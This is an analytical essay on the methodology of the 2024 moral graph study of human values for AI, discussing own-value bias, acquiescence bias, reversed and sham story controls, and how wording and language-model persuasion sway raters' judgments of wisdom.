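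Both sides favoured moves towards their own views, but the second gap is less than a third the size of the first. This may be because the liberal changes included some that plenty of conservatives would welcome, such as a greedy person becoming generous and a vandal leaving abortion clinics alone. The participants rated how true a change was to the self, which is not the same as how wise it was. But they rated morally good changes as truer to the self than bad ones, so their ratings seem to reflect approval at least in part.

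### A worked example

The own-value effect is the extra endorsement a value receives from people who already hold it. To measure it, researchers need to split the ratings of each transition by the raters' own values. The table shows this split for two invented transitions, each rated by 100 people.

| Raters | Number | Call A→B a gain | Call C→D a gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the starting value | 20 | 60% | 30% |
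| Hold neither value | 30 | 70% | 40% |
| Hold the new value | 50 | 90% | 90% |
| Everyone | 100 | 78% | 63% |

Among people who hold neither value, 70% approve of changing from A to B. Among B-holders, 90% approve, and the 20-point difference is the own-value effect for B. A majority of A-holders also approve, but at 60% their approval is 10 points lower than that of people who hold neither value, presumably because they are attached to A.

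A simple majority rule would add both arrows to the graph, but C→D would pass only because half the raters already hold D. Most of the others reject the step. Overall approval also depends on who takes part. If 50 of the raters of A→B had held A and 20 had held B, overall approval would have been 69% instead of 78%, even with the same approval rate within each group.

We can put a rough number on how much more an A-holder's approval is worth. Suppose that A-holders approve 60% of the time if B really is wiser and 30% of the time if it isn't, while B-holders approve 90% and 80% of the time. These numbers are invented too. One approval from an A-holder then multiplies the odds that B is wiser by

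$$\frac{0.6}{0.3} = 2,$$

and one approval from a B-holder multiplies them by

$$\frac{0.9}{0.8} \approx 1.13.$$

It would take about six approvals from B-holders to match one from an A-holder. A B-holder's refusal is stronger evidence than an A-holder's, because it goes against the B-holder's own value. If a B-holder says that moving to B was no gain, the odds that it was a gain are halved (0.1/0.2), whereas a refusal from an A-holder reduces them to 57% of what they were (0.4/0.7).

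People who hold neither value have nothing to defend, but they may know A only from a card with four lines on it. A-holders know what discipline has done for them and what they would lose by giving it up, so their ratings may deserve more trust. John Stuart Mill thought the best judges of two pleasures were people who had experienced both. By that standard, the ideal rater used to live by A and now lives by B. Such people are among the B-holders, whose approval the calculation above discounts. Some of them may hold B because they found it wiser, in which case part of the 20-point effect comes from experience rather than bias. Asking B-holders whether they ever lived by A would help separate the two, although converts also have a motive to think well of their conversion.

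Testing a single arrow this way requires about 190 A-holders to distinguish 60% approval from an even split, by the same statistical standards as in the popularity experiment. The 2024 study had roughly 500 participants and 85 values, or about six holders per value, so only an average over many arrows could be informative. The Meaning Alignment Institute released data on its participants and their contributions along with its write-up, so researchers may be able to compute such an average without new interviews.

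### What the 89% figure measures

In an appendix to their 2024 paper, Klingefjord and colleagues write that they asked people with a "less wise" value whether they endorsed the winning, wiser value over their own, and that in 89% of cases they did. These people seem to have endorsed a change away from their own value. If so, this would be the best evidence in the study that the ratings track something other than what raters already believe.

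The appendix refers back to the paper's section on legitimacy, which describes a different question. There, the researchers showed participants their own value and two of its neighbours in the finished graph, one that other people had voted wiser and one that they had voted less wise. When asked whether their value had ended up in a fair position, 89% of participants agreed. The abstract gives a third wording, that 89% thought the final graph was fair even if their own value wasn't voted the wisest.

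A person can accept a value's position as fair without preferring the value above it, just as a voter can accept that an election was fair without thinking the better candidate won. The interview with the participant who wanted ChatGPT to do what Jesus would want produced a card called "Religious Adherence". The winner in that card's branch of the graph was "Faith-anchored personal growth", which asks ChatGPT to consider a person's own relationship with their faith and the importance of their conscience. Someone who objects to encouraging Muslims and Buddhists in their beliefs might like that card less than their own. They could still call the placement fair because the votes were counted properly, or because their value had at least beaten another one.

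The question participants answered therefore supports the claim about fairness, but the appendix overstates the result. Fairness still matters to a project that wants the public to accept its results, and many people might have resented seeing their value placed below someone else's. But the 89% figure doesn't measure how many A-holders think B is wiser.

The two descriptions also cover different people. The appendix covers only those whose value lost to another, while the legitimacy section covers participants generally, some of whom may have held a winning value and so had an easy reason to be content. This difference matters less than the wording, because if 30% of participants had held winning values and all of them had called the result fair, the figure for everyone else would still be 84%.

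Even a direct question about endorsement would have been hard to interpret at that stage, because participants may have deferred to other people's votes. They had to know which neighbour others had voted wiser to judge their value's position. A cleaner version would show A-holders the two cards without any votes and ask which one ChatGPT should use.

### Agreement between Republicans and Democrats

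The Meaning Alignment Institute also reports that Republicans and Democrats came up with slightly different values in their interviews, but that in "many instances" a Republican and a Democrat who had backed different values both judged a third value wiser. The researchers drew arrows without looking at party, so the method did not favour such cases. If participants had only defended their own side's values, these cases should have been rare.

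The write-up doesn't give a rate, and a footnote explains how the team found the cases. They searched for a Republican who voted for value A and a Democrat who voted for value B, where the Republican rated C wiser than A and the Democrat rated C wiser than B. One person from each party is enough for a match, and this is a very low bar. Suppose five Republicans rate the step from A to C, five Democrats rate the step from B to C, and each approves with a probability of only 30%. The chance of at least one approval in each party is

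$$(1 - 0.7^5)^2 \approx 0.69.$$

So about two thirds of such triplets would count as agreement across parties even though most people on both sides rejected the third value. If the probability of approval were 60%, 98% would. The search shows that such agreement happens, but not that it is typical. A more informative number would be the share of all Republicans holding A, and of all Democrats holding B, who thought C was wiser. Party is also a rough proxy for a person's own value when the parties' values differ only slightly.

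### When the new value is also the common one

A-holders might approve of a move to B because they think most people believe in B. The earlier experiments on the common-is-moral heuristic suggest this could happen, and it would produce the same majority among A-holders as a real judgment of wisdom. A move from discipline to curiosity is therefore a poor test if curiosity is in fashion among parents. Researchers also need transitions towards rare values, and ratings from people on both sides of each transition. The table shows which answer each bias would push raters towards in the four groups of this two-by-two design.

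| | The new value is common | The new value is rare |
|---|---|---|
| **Rater holds the new value** | Own-value effect: yes. Popularity: yes. | Own-value effect: yes. Popularity: no. |
| **Rater holds the old value** | Own-value effect: no. Popularity: yes. | Own-value effect: no. Popularity: no. |

The most informative group, at the bottom right, is people who hold a common value and judge a move to a rare one. Both biases push them towards no, so a majority for yes would need another explanation. That could be wisdom, but it could also be a habit of saying yes or a persuasive story. This group is also much easier to recruit than people who already hold the rare value.

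With all four groups, researchers can also estimate the size of each bias. Suppose, again using invented figures, that approval is 90% and 80% in the top row and 65% and 55% in the bottom row. Approval is then 25 points higher among people who hold the new value than among those who hold the old one, and 10 points higher when the new value is common. The informative group still approves by a small majority, 55%.

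Raters' beliefs about what is common matter more here than the number of cards in the pool. In *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, participants gave higher ratings to changes they thought fitted social norms, with correlations of 0.21 for liberal changes and 0.16 for conservative ones. Tappin and McKay found that people tend to see their own traits in the average person, so a parent who believes in discipline may think most parents do, whatever the interviews show. This is another reason to have raters guess how common each value is.

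A further difficulty in comparing different transitions is that some values may have become common because they are wise, which would be a good reason for higher approval. Telling random groups of raters different figures for the same value, as in the experiment described earlier, avoids this problem.

### Polite or half-hearted agreement

An A-holder's approval counts for more only if giving up A is a sacrifice for them. In the 2024 study, that sacrifice may have been very small. Many participants may have put their value into words for the first time only minutes before. The new value was also often close to the old one because of how the software matched stories to raters, and someone who moves between two similar ideas of good parenting gives up very little.

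Attachment makes a large difference in the true-self study. "Somewhat liberal" participants rated changes in a conservative direction 5.30 on average, "very liberal" participants 4.89 and "extremely liberal" participants 4.34. Researchers running a moral graph study could ask people how much their value matters to them before they read any stories, then check whether the most committed A-holders also approve of the move to B. They should also ask whether these people already live by B, because the interview produces only one card about one scenario. Most parents presumably care about both discipline and curiosity, and a parent who holds both isn't going against their own view by choosing curiosity.

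Some people may want to give up a value they hold. The narrator of the discipline story was exhausted by routines, and a tired parent might be glad to hear that curiosity works better. That parent would be approving a change that goes against their stated value but is convenient for them. A move from an easy value to a more demanding one would be a better test, because people would have no reason of loyalty to their old value or of comfort to endorse it.

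Politeness is harder to rule out. Participants had just spent several minutes with an attentive chatbot, and the stories presented each change as progress. Some participants were eager to help, and one wrote of being "honored to be part of this process". Such people may hesitate to tell the researchers that the person in the story learned nothing. They might answer differently if their answers had consequences, for example if a model would use B instead of A when advising them about their own children. The Meaning Alignment Institute itself expects satisfaction with moral graphs to fall once the graphs have effects that some people disagree with.

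## The tendency to say yes, and testing transitions in reverse

Politeness towards a chatbot can be part of acquiescence bias, the habit of saying yes whatever the question. Survey researchers have studied this bias for more than fifty years. A rater with this habit approves of every transition they read, so a moral graph could gain arrows that few raters had considered on their merits.

### Why people say yes

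More than a hundred studies have found that some respondents agree with almost any assertion, according to Saris, Revilla and colleagues (2010), in *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Item-Specific Response Options*. They describe three explanations, each with some evidence. Some people are agreeable by temperament and want to avoid friction. Others assume that the researchers believe the statement and defer to them, especially if they see the researchers as their social superiors. The third explanation, from co-author Jon Krosnick, is that answering carefully takes effort, so some respondents settle for an answer that seems good enough, which he calls satisficing. People testing a claim tend to look for reasons to believe it before reasons to doubt it, so those who stop early usually agree.

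All three explanations could apply to the question "did this person become wiser?" An agreeable rater who says no has to contradict a narrator who has just described a personal breakthrough. A deferential rater can easily guess which answer the researchers expect, because the story presents the change as progress. A hurried rater who looks for signs of new wisdom will find them quickly, because GPT-4 was told to include them. The astronomy story contains no signs to the contrary, such as a project the narrator abandoned when the excitement wore off.

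To measure the tendency to say yes, researchers show one random group a statement and another group its opposite. Without any bias, the share who agree with the statement should equal the share who disagree with its opposite. Hill and Roberts (2025) stand by their main finding in *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions*, a correction to their 2023 article. They found that the bias inflated estimates of such beliefs by up to 50% in surveys in the United States and China. In one American survey, 24% agreed that regular people sometimes need to be "a little violent" to make sure votes are counted correctly, while only 12% disagreed with the statement that they do not need to be.

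The size of the bias depends heavily on who takes the survey. Cruz, Bouyamourn and Ornstein (2026) repeated part of Hill and Roberts's experiment in *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias*. On the same online platform, the average gap between the two wordings was 11.7 percentage points, compared with 14.7 in the original data. On a panel with more reliable respondents, it was 4.9 points.

Their comparison also explained a puzzling link between education and yes-saying. Hill and Roberts had first reported more yes-saying among less educated people, but this came from a coding error that affected 14 respondents. The corrected data showed the most yes-saying among people who reported postgraduate degrees. This pattern persisted on the original platform even among people who passed every attention check, but education made no difference on the better panel. Cruz and colleagues conclude that inattentive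 and dishonest respondents had produced the pattern.

Klingefjord and colleagues recruited through a different platform, Prolific, and asked a different kind of question, so these figures are only a rough guide to the yes-saying in their study. The bias could also affect the reported agreement between parties. Hill and Roberts found more yes-saying among strongly ideological respondents. If committed Republicans and committed Democrats both say yes more readily than other people, they will often appear to agree that some third value is wiser. The mistake about education is a reason to be cautious about the finding on ideology too.

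### The reversed-transition control

The same method works for stories. In a reversed-transition control, one random group reads about a person who moves from value A to value B, and another reads about a person who does the reverse. For discipline and curiosity, the second group might read about a narrator who used to take up every new interest and never became good at anything. A friend persuades the narrator to practise the guitar for twenty minutes every morning. A year later the narrator can play, and concludes that routine is a surer way to grow.

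The two stories need to be equally good, because a clumsy reversed story would make the original direction look wiser than it is. The same model should write both, with the same instructions and length. Separate readers could check that neither is more convincingly written. The cards should also change places. Participants in the 2024 study saw the old value on the left and the new one on the right. If the reversed test kept this layout, a rater who merely prefers the card on the right would approve of both directions, as a habitual yes-sayer does.

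Suppose that a share $a$ of raters always says yes and that everyone else approves of exactly one direction. Let $t$ be the share of these other raters who favour A→B. The yes rates for the two stories are then

$$y_{AB} = a + (1-a)\,t \qquad \text{and} \qquad y_{BA} = a + (1-a)(1-t).$$

Their sum is $1 + a$, because a rater with a real opinion would say yes to one of the stories and a habitual yes-sayer would say yes to both. If 70% approve of A→B and 60% approve of B→A, the sum is 1.30 and $a$ is 0.30. The share of the other raters who favour A→B is

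$$t = \frac{y_{AB} - a}{1 - a} = \frac{0.70 - 0.30}{0.70} \approx 0.57.$$

Counting only the refusals gives the same answer, since habitual yes-sayers never refuse. In two groups of 100 people, 30 refuse A→B and 40 refuse B→A, so 40 of the 70 refusals, or 57%, favor A→B. That is a narrow majority, even though 70% of the first group accepted A→B.

Under these assumptions, an arrow has real majority support only if its yes rate exceeds $(1+a)/2$. With $a$ at 0.30, the threshold is 65%. It would be about 52% if raters said yes as habitually as people on Cruz's better panel, and about 57% with the bias in Hill and Roberts's original data. For an arrow with fifteen ratings, moving from 52% to 57% could raise the number of approvals needed from eight to nine.

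The correction also affects the evidence from people who approve of a change away from their own value. If 60% of people who hold value A call the move to B a gain, but 30% of all those who hold A would have said yes to anything, then only 43% of the rest favour B.

Hill and Roberts propose a correction that averages the results from the two versions. Here, the average of the 70% who approve of A→B and the 40% who refuse B→A is 55%. This is lower than the formula above gives because averaging assigns half of the yes-sayers to each direction, while the formula leaves them out. Both methods put A→B above 50% whenever more people approve of it than of its reverse, so comparing the two yes rates is a better rule for drawing arrows than checking whether one of them exceeds 50%.

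Reliably detecting the difference between 70% and 60% for a single arrow takes about 350 raters in each direction, as in the popularity experiment. Estimating the average amount of yes-saying across a whole graph takes far fewer ratings per arrow. If the 2024 study had reversed one story in five, it would have collected up to 300 reversed ratings and 1,200 ordinary ones. That would have been enough to estimate the average $a$ to within six or seven percentage points, if raters never refused both directions.

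### Raters who refuse both directions

In practice, some raters will say no to both stories. A parent who thinks discipline and curiosity meet different needs could read either one and say that the narrator did not become wiser. Survey questions about simpler matters have the same problem. In one experiment that Saris and colleagues report, some people read that doctors usually discuss a treatment with their patient before deciding on it, and others read that doctors rarely do. Someone who believes doctors do so half the time could reasonably disagree with both statements.

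If a share $r$ of raters refuses both directions, the two yes rates sum to $1 + a - r$. Subtracting 1 then gives $a - r$, which is less than $a$, the true share of yes-sayers. When yes-sayers and refusers are equally common, the result is zero, even though both groups are present. The table shows two invented groups of raters that would give identical results in a reversed-transition control.

| | Nobody refuses both | 15% refuse both |
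|---|---|---|
| Always say yes | 30% | 45% |
| Approve only of A→B | 40% | 25% |
| Approve only of B→A | 30% | 15% |
| Refuse both | 0% | 15% |
| **Yes to the A→B story** | **70%** | **70%** |
| **Yes to the B→A story** | **60%** | **60%** |
| **Yes to a sham story** | **30%** | **45%** |

Both groups favour A→B by ten percentage points, so we can trust the direction of the arrow. But only a quarter of raters in the second group believe that moving from A to B makes a person wiser.

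The last row shows how to tell the groups apart. A sham transition is a story about a move between two unrelated values, told as if it were a gain in wisdom. For example, a narrator who used to look out for what interests a child might come to care about stating how strong the evidence for a claim is. Both are worth attending to, but neither clarifies or replaces the other. If only habitual yes-sayers approve of this story, its yes rate is $a$. Subtracting $a$ from each of the other two rates gives the shares who approve of only one direction, and the remaining people refuse both.

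Some raters will approve of a sham story for reasons other than a habit of saying yes, so the sham rate will be higher than the share of habitual yes-sayers. They may think that anyone who reflects on their life becomes wiser, or the model may have invented a convincing link between the two values. Subtracting the sham rate is still useful, because approval that raters would give to any story of personal growth can't help rank values.

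Sham stories would also test a requirement that the Meaning Alignment Institute set for its own method. The institute hopes that a superintelligent AI could one day propose new values and that people could check its reasoning. It writes that this will work only if an AI cannot produce moral reasoning that "sounds good" for arbitrary transitions. If GPT-4 could get people to approve moves between values that researchers had paired at random, the requirement would already be unmet.

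A rater may also approve of both directions after careful thought. A rigid person can become wiser by learning curiosity, and a scattered person can become wiser by learning discipline. Such a rater raises the sum of the two yes rates just as a yes-sayer does, but would say no to a sham. If the reversed stories give a much higher estimate of yes-saying than the shams do, many raters probably think that people who lack either value can become wiser by learning it. This would be a different problem from yes-saying, because under the 2024 paper's definition A and B can't each make the other unnecessary.

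### Asking a different question

Researchers could also try to prevent yes-saying by wording questions differently. Saris and colleagues compared agree/disagree questions with item-specific ones, whose answer options describe what is being asked about. An agree/disagree question might ask whether you agree that your health is excellent, while an item-specific one asks whether your health is excellent, good, fair or bad. In experiments within the European Social Survey, the same people answered questions on a topic in two formats, about an hour apart. The researchers used these answers to estimate each question's quality, which is the share of the variation in answers that reflects the opinion the question is about.

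For two of three questions about doctors, the item-specific versions averaged about 0.75 in quality across 14 countries. The agree/disagree versions scored about 0.4 when the statement said "usually" and about 0.2 when it said "rarely". The third question asked whether doctors keep the whole truth from their patients. Its item-specific version scored only 0.21, probably because patients can't know. In a second experiment, about people's jobs, item-specific questions averaged about 0.8 across ten countries. Statements that people rated from "not at all true" to "very true" averaged about 0.6, although they did better than the item-specific questions in Belgium.

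Yes-saying may not be the main reason for these differences. In the experiment about jobs, the statements did worse almost entirely because of random error, whereas a consistent habit of agreeing would have produced a systematic effect of the format. The format did have a large systematic effect in the experiment about doctors, but other habits in using the scale could also have caused it. The results are good evidence that item-specific questions work better, but weaker evidence about why.

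The answer options given to raters of transitions therefore matter, and the two accounts of the 2024 study describe them differently. "Yes, no or not sure" is close to an agree/disagree format. The four options in the institute's 2023 write-up, which include an increase and a decrease in wisdom, are closer to an item-specific format and should invite less yes-saying.

Forced choice would go further by having raters read both stories and say which of the two people became wiser, so a tendency to say yes would favor neither answer. Cruz and colleagues recommend something similar for surveys about political beliefs, where respondents see a claim and its opposite together and choose the more likely one. In a moral graph, though, raters who see no difference would still have to choose. If fifteen of them choose at random between curiosity and a healthy family environment, one value is certain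 to win a majority. Each comparison also takes twice as much reading. Showing only the two cards, without the stories, would be quicker, but people might then choose the value they like better, which the stories were meant to prevent.

Balanced wording keeps a single story but asks half the raters whether the person became wiser and the other half whether the person became less wise, so habitual yes-sayers push the results in opposite directions. Splitting the raters halves the number of ratings for each wording. The method also works only if people are equally inclined to say yes to both questions, and they may not be, since calling a stranger less wise is rude. *Acquiescence Bias and Criterion Validity* (2026) reports 160 tests of how yes-saying distorts the relationships between people's attitudes, and finds that the estimates depend on whether researchers use balanced questions and which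 statistical model they choose.

Balanced wording also can't detect the influence of the story. A rater persuaded by the story will say yes to "wiser" and no to "less wise", just as someone with a considered opinion would. If a reversed story persuades the same rater as easily, the reversed-transition control will show it. Using both methods would help separate a habit of saying yes from a readiness to believe whatever the story implies.

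An option such as "no real difference" lets raters openly reject both directions, so researchers don't have to infer how many do. But it also gives people who don't want to think an easy way out. If five of fifteen raters choose it, only ten are left to decide the direction. "Not sure" can't replace it, because it mixes people who see no difference with people who can't decide. On Cruz's better panel, the wording of a claim seemed to affect answers most when "not sure" was available.

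The most practical design is probably to offer four answers (wiser, less wise, no real difference, not sure), reverse some stories at random and add a few sham ones. Participants would have no extra reading, and researchers would need forced choice only for the arrows that remained in doubt.

### What the 2024 study shows about yes-saying

Neither Klingefjord and colleagues nor the institute's write-up mentions shams or a control group that read reversed stories. The released data might still help, because each participant rated three stories. If everyone had a 70% chance of approving of each story, 34% of participants would approve of all three. If 30% always said yes and the others approved 57% of the time, overall approval would still be 70%, but 43% of participants would approve of all three. An excess of people with three approvals would not prove that they were saying yes out of habit,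 since the software chose all three stories to suit the participant's own value. Finding no excess would be some evidence against such a habit.

The researchers' main evidence that raters agreed on direction is that only 2 of 71 potential arrows were too contested to keep. They also report leaving out unresolved conflicts about 4% of the time. Such low figures rule out that raters chose at random between an increase and a decrease in wisdom, or that Americans were deeply split over most of these transitions. In either case, a substantial minority would have objected to far more of the arrows.

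But raters who habitually say yes would produce the same low figure, because they would never say that an arrow should run the other way. So would raters who are unwilling to call a stranger's progress a decline. The figure would be much stronger evidence if other raters had read the same 71 transitions in reverse and rejected most of them. The institute calls the two rejected arrows "bidirectional", which may mean that the software happened to write stories in both directions for some pairs. If so, the released data might contain a small accidental version of this control, though without random assignment.

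The paper reports no winner between curiosity and a healthy family environment, which is some evidence that raters did not approve of everything. If they read stories about this pair and rejected them, they were distinguishing shifts in focus from gains in wisdom, as the researchers wanted. But the paper gives no vote counts for the pair, and there would also be no arrow between the two values if GPT-4 had never written a story about them.

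Another result from the study is similarly ambiguous. When participants picked wise cards for their scenario, they chose 38.2% of the cards from that scenario and 38.3% of the cards from the other two. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that the values generalize to new situations. If 500 people each saw six cards, about half of them from their own scenario, the margin of error on the difference is about 3.5 percentage points, so a large preference for cards from the same scenario is unlikely.

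Equal approval could also mean that participants paid little attention to the scenario. They approved only 38% of the six cards, or two or three, but they may have picked the ones that sounded nicest. If values depend on context as heavily as the researchers argue, we would expect cards written for a scenario to have at least some advantage in it.

The software's matching may explain part of the result, because it showed participants a card from another scenario only if the card resembled something they already cared about. Many cards may also be general advice about how a chatbot should treat people, which would apply almost anywhere. To test for these effects, researchers could add a few cards that plainly don't fit the scenario, such as a card about checking eyewitness accounts of a riot for the girl considering an abortion. The 38% rate for cards from other scenarios would be good evidence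 that the values generalize if participants chose the ill-fitting cards 10% of the time, but if they chose them 35% of the time, the 38% would mostly show that people like well-meaning cards.

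## How wording and eloquence affect which value seems wiser

Raters may have called the narrator of the curiosity story wiser because the story was pleasant to read. A reversed story about practising the guitar would reveal this only if it were equally pleasant to read. How much this matters depends on how much good writing can change a judgment when the content stays the same. Psychologists have mostly studied the effect of wording on judgments of truth, using rhymes, neat phrasing and repeated statements.

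### Why text that is easy to read feels truer

Processing fluency is the ease with which a person takes in information. According to Schwarz (2018), in *Of fluency, beauty, and truth*, this ease is part of what makes a statement seem beautiful or true. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, explain that people learn to treat ease as a sign of truth because the two frequently go together in everyday life. But *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* points out that people notice the feeling of ease more readily than its cause. A claim can feel right because the argument for it is coherent, or because the text stands out clearly from its background.

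Rhyme is useful for testing the effect of wording, because changing one word can remove it and leave the meaning nearly the same. McGlone and Tofighbakhsh (1999), in *The Keats heuristic*, took 30 unfamiliar rhyming sayings from dictionaries, such as "Woes unite foes". They wrote two non-rhyming versions of each, such as "Woes unite enemies". Sixty students rated how accurately the sayings described human behaviour on a nine-point scale. The rhyming versions averaged 6.38 and the non-rhyming versions 5.15 and 5.33, although students found all three about equally easy to understand. When the researchers asked whether rhyming sayings describe people more accurately, all 60 students said no.

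Rhyme may not explain the whole gap, because some of the new versions were clumsier. "Great spenders are bad lenders" became "Great spenders are bad loaners", and students may have rated it lower because the English was awkward. The researchers also left out sayings that expressed value judgments, because they thought people might hesitate to call these accurate or inaccurate. A wisdom rating is a value judgment, so the result applies to it only by analogy.

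Another figure of speech had a much smaller effect. In *Beauty and truth, truth and beauty* (2020), Kara-Yakoubian, Walker and colleagues studied sentences that repeat words in reverse order, such as "Success is getting what you want. Happiness is wanting what you get." Across four studies, 797 participants rated these sentences 0.04 to 0.20 points more accurate than paraphrases without the pattern. The difference was statistically significant in three studies, but was always less than a tenth of a standard deviation. In the fourth study, participants also judged the patterned sentences in about 11% less time, and this speed partly explained the higher ratings.

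Concrete statements may not feel truer than abstract ones. Earlier research suggested that they do, but in two experiments for a thesis, Henderson found no effect large enough to matter. This is mildly reassuring about the curiosity story, which describes curiosity through a particular conversation about astronomy but describes discipline only in general terms.

### Repetition

Repeating a statement also makes it easier to process. Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021), in *The Trajectory of Truth*, had 567 people rate the truth of statements they had seen before alongside new ones. Repeated statements averaged 4.52 and new ones 4.14, and the difference appeared whether people waited a few minutes or a month. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, combined 182 such studies with 31,184 participants. After a correction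 for the tendency of small studies to report larger effects, repetition raised truth ratings by an average of 0.37 standard deviations.

Because the software in the moral graph study matched stories to the value a rater had just described, a story could restate the rater's own idea in other words. Ye and colleagues found no significant difference between the effects of repeating a statement's gist and repeating it word for word, so part of the own-value effect could come from familiarity.

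Popular values can benefit in the same way. Hassan and Barber showed people trivia statements up to 27 times, and the statements seemed truer the more often people had seen them. A parent who has read a dozen articles praising curiosity may find the story convincing because its ideas are familiar, without thinking about how many other parents agree. Telling this parent that only 15% of people hold the value would not undo the familiarity, so an experiment that varies such figures could underestimate the influence of popularity.

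For moral judgments, the effect of repetition is harder to predict. In seven experiments with 3,301 participants, *The Moral Repetition Effect* (Effron, 2022) found that people judged a transgression less severely after reading the same description of it several times. *Repeatedly Encountered Descriptions of Wrongdoing Seem More True but Less Unethical* reports a similar result from everyday life. The researchers texted 607 American adults headlines about corporate wrongdoing, such as a cosmetics company harming animals. After 15 days, participants rated the wrongdoings they had read about as less unethical than new ones. Repetition could therefore make a rater more certain that rigid routines exhaust people but less troubled by it.

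### Moral persuasion by language models

A language model can supply arguments as well as write smoothly. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, instructed one version of OpenAI's GPT-4o to reason from moral rules and another to reason from consequences. 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with one of the two versions before judging it again. Two weeks after that, they judged the dilemmas alone again. The researchers used the answers to estimate separately how strongly each person objected to causing harm and how strongly they favoured the best overall outcome.

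Each version moved people towards its own principle. Just after the conversations, the two groups differed by a *d* of 0.90 in their attachment to rules and 0.98 in their concern for outcomes. Two weeks later, the differences were 0.53 and 0.73. Because the dilemmas were the same each time, some participants may have remembered their earlier answers, so the later figures could overstate how much their general outlook had changed.

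In a second experiment, 274 Americans talked to one of the versions or to neither, then gave their views on 11 policies, including mandatory vaccination and restrictions on gun ownership. The rule-based version strengthened people's attachment to rules, and stronger attachment was associated with less willingness to vote for each of the policies. Concern for outcomes had no comparable effect among people who had talked to the other version. The finding about policies is indirect because it assumes that the change in moral leanings caused the difference in policy views.

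GPT-4o could persuade people to accept either principle, so their acceptance doesn't show which principle is wiser. These effects may not be the same size for transition stories, because participants in the first experiment had an average of 49 exchanges with the model, while a rater in the 2024 moral graph study read three short stories. Lyu and colleagues also did not vary the style while keeping the arguments fixed, so we don't know how much of the persuasion came from the reasons rather than the prose.

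### How the story prompt argues for one side

The instructions for writing a transition story are written as if the change was an improvement. GPT-4 first had to answer what both values were really about, what became clear about the first value, and how each item on its card changed. None of these questions allows the answer that nothing became clearer. None covers what the person lost, or how the new value would look to someone who still lived by the old one.

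For discipline and curiosity, GPT-4 wrote that curiosity can drive achievement and personal growth more powerfully "than discipline alone". It then reinterpreted each item on the discipline card. It wrote that curious people could also provide inspiring examples, replaced strategies for instilling discipline with guiding someone towards their passions, and added that following one's curiosity could bring an even more fulfilling sense of achievement.

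A parent who thinks children need both discipline and curiosity could agree that discipline alone is not enough. The finished story drops the word "alone," and its narrator says there was "no need for discipline or force." Raters saw only this stronger claim. It fits the paper's definition of wisdom better, since B is supposed to make A unnecessary, but the model had generated no reason for going that far.

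The wording also favours curiosity. The narrator has to "push" under discipline and ends up "exhausted and uninspired", while under curiosity their mind is "buzzing with questions". They conclude that curiosity is more "sustainable", although the only evidence is one subject that held their attention for hours. A rater could easily accept that conclusion because the sentence sounds reasonable.

The same questions would work just as well in the other direction, because the format makes it easy to argue for whichever value comes second. GPT-4 could answer that curiosity and discipline were both about achievement, and that regular practice can take a person further than enthusiasm alone. It could then say that eyes lighting up with interest is a good start, but that the deepest interest comes from getting good at something.

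Klingefjord and colleagues call this susceptibility to the model's bias an "obvious drawback" of their method, and they leave open "the degree to which participants can be swayed one way or another". They are more confident when they discuss how people might one day check the moral reasoning of a superintelligent AI, where they say the stories show that people can assess claimed gains in wisdom. The study can't support this conclusion until someone has measured how easily a convincing story sways raters.

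The researchers hope to replace the generated stories with real ones from users' conversations. This would remove the argument built into the prompt, but real narrators differ in how well they write, so the values of articulate people could gain an advantage.

### Varying style and direction together

To measure the influence of style, researchers could write each transition in a plain and an eloquent version, and in both directions. They would start with a list of events and reasons for each direction and give the same list to the writers of both versions. A plain version of the curiosity story might read as follows:

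> I used to rely on routines and role models, and I was often tired. Then a friend and I talked about astronomy, and I read about it for several hours without forcing myself. I now think curiosity is a better way to learn.

Separate readers should check that the eloquent version adds no new reasons. McGlone and Tofighbakhsh ran a similar check with 20 students before their main experiment. From 50 sayings, they kept the 30 that none of the students recognised and for which none saw a difference in meaning between the versions.

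Each rater would read one of the four versions. The table shows invented approval rates.

| | Discipline to curiosity | Curiosity to discipline | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 60% | 50% | 55% |
| Eloquent | 75% | 65% | 70% |
| **Average** | **67.5%** | **57.5%** | |

Raters approve of the move to curiosity 10 percentage points more often than the move to discipline, but they approve of eloquent stories 15 points more often than plain ones. If researchers compared a plain story about curiosity with an eloquent one about discipline, approval would be 60% and 65%, and the arrow would point to discipline. With the styles swapped, approval would be 75% and 50%, and curiosity would appear to lead by 25 points. A habit of saying yes could not explain the effect of either direction or style, since it would raise approval of all four versions.

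Researchers would need about 360 raters for each direction to detect the 10-point difference reliably. They could also measure the effect of style with the same 720 people by having half of each group read the plain version and half the eloquent one.

Eloquence might also help one direction more than the other. Suppose both plain stories received 55% approval, but the eloquent story about curiosity received 80% and the eloquent story about discipline 60%. Raters would then prefer curiosity only when its story was eloquent. This could happen because a sudden passion makes a better story than a year of daily practice. Testing whether style helps one direction more takes about four times as many raters as testing for an average difference of the same size, so researchers would probably need to combine results from many transitions.

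### Why one writer is not enough

Recruiting more raters doesn't solve the problem if they all read the same story, because any advantage in the writing affects all of them. Suppose that differences between stories about the same transition shift approval by a typical 8 percentage points (one standard deviation), and that true approval is about 60%. With $k$ stories and $n$ raters spread evenly among them, the standard error of the estimated approval rate is roughly

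$$\sqrt{\frac{0.08^2}{k} + \frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{n}}.$$

This is 8.1 percentage points with one story and 1,000 raters, but 6.3 with four stories and only 100 raters. A fixed budget is therefore better spent on more stories before many more raters.

The stories should also come from different writers, including people and several language models. GPT-4 wrote all the stories in the 2024 study, and if it writes more persuasively about self-expression than about duty, values about self-expression would have an advantage throughout the graph. Asking GPT-4 for four versions of each story would average out chance differences in wording but not this tendency. Each writer should write stories in both directions, or researchers might mistake a writer's skill for the merit of a value.

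Raters could also get help looking past style. In *Birds of a feather flock conjointly (?)* (2000), another study of rhyming sayings, the advantage of rhyme shrank when the researchers cautioned people to separate poetic qualities from meaning. General warnings may not work as well. Ye and colleagues found that warning people that some statements might be false made no reliable difference to the effect of repetition. But the effect was much smaller when people had judged whether a statement was true the first time they saw it (0.10 standard deviations, compared with 0.42 after an unrelated task). Asking raters to write down the narrator's reason before they judge the change might encourage similar scrutiny, although McGlone and Tofighbakhsh's students favoured rhymes even while judging accuracy.

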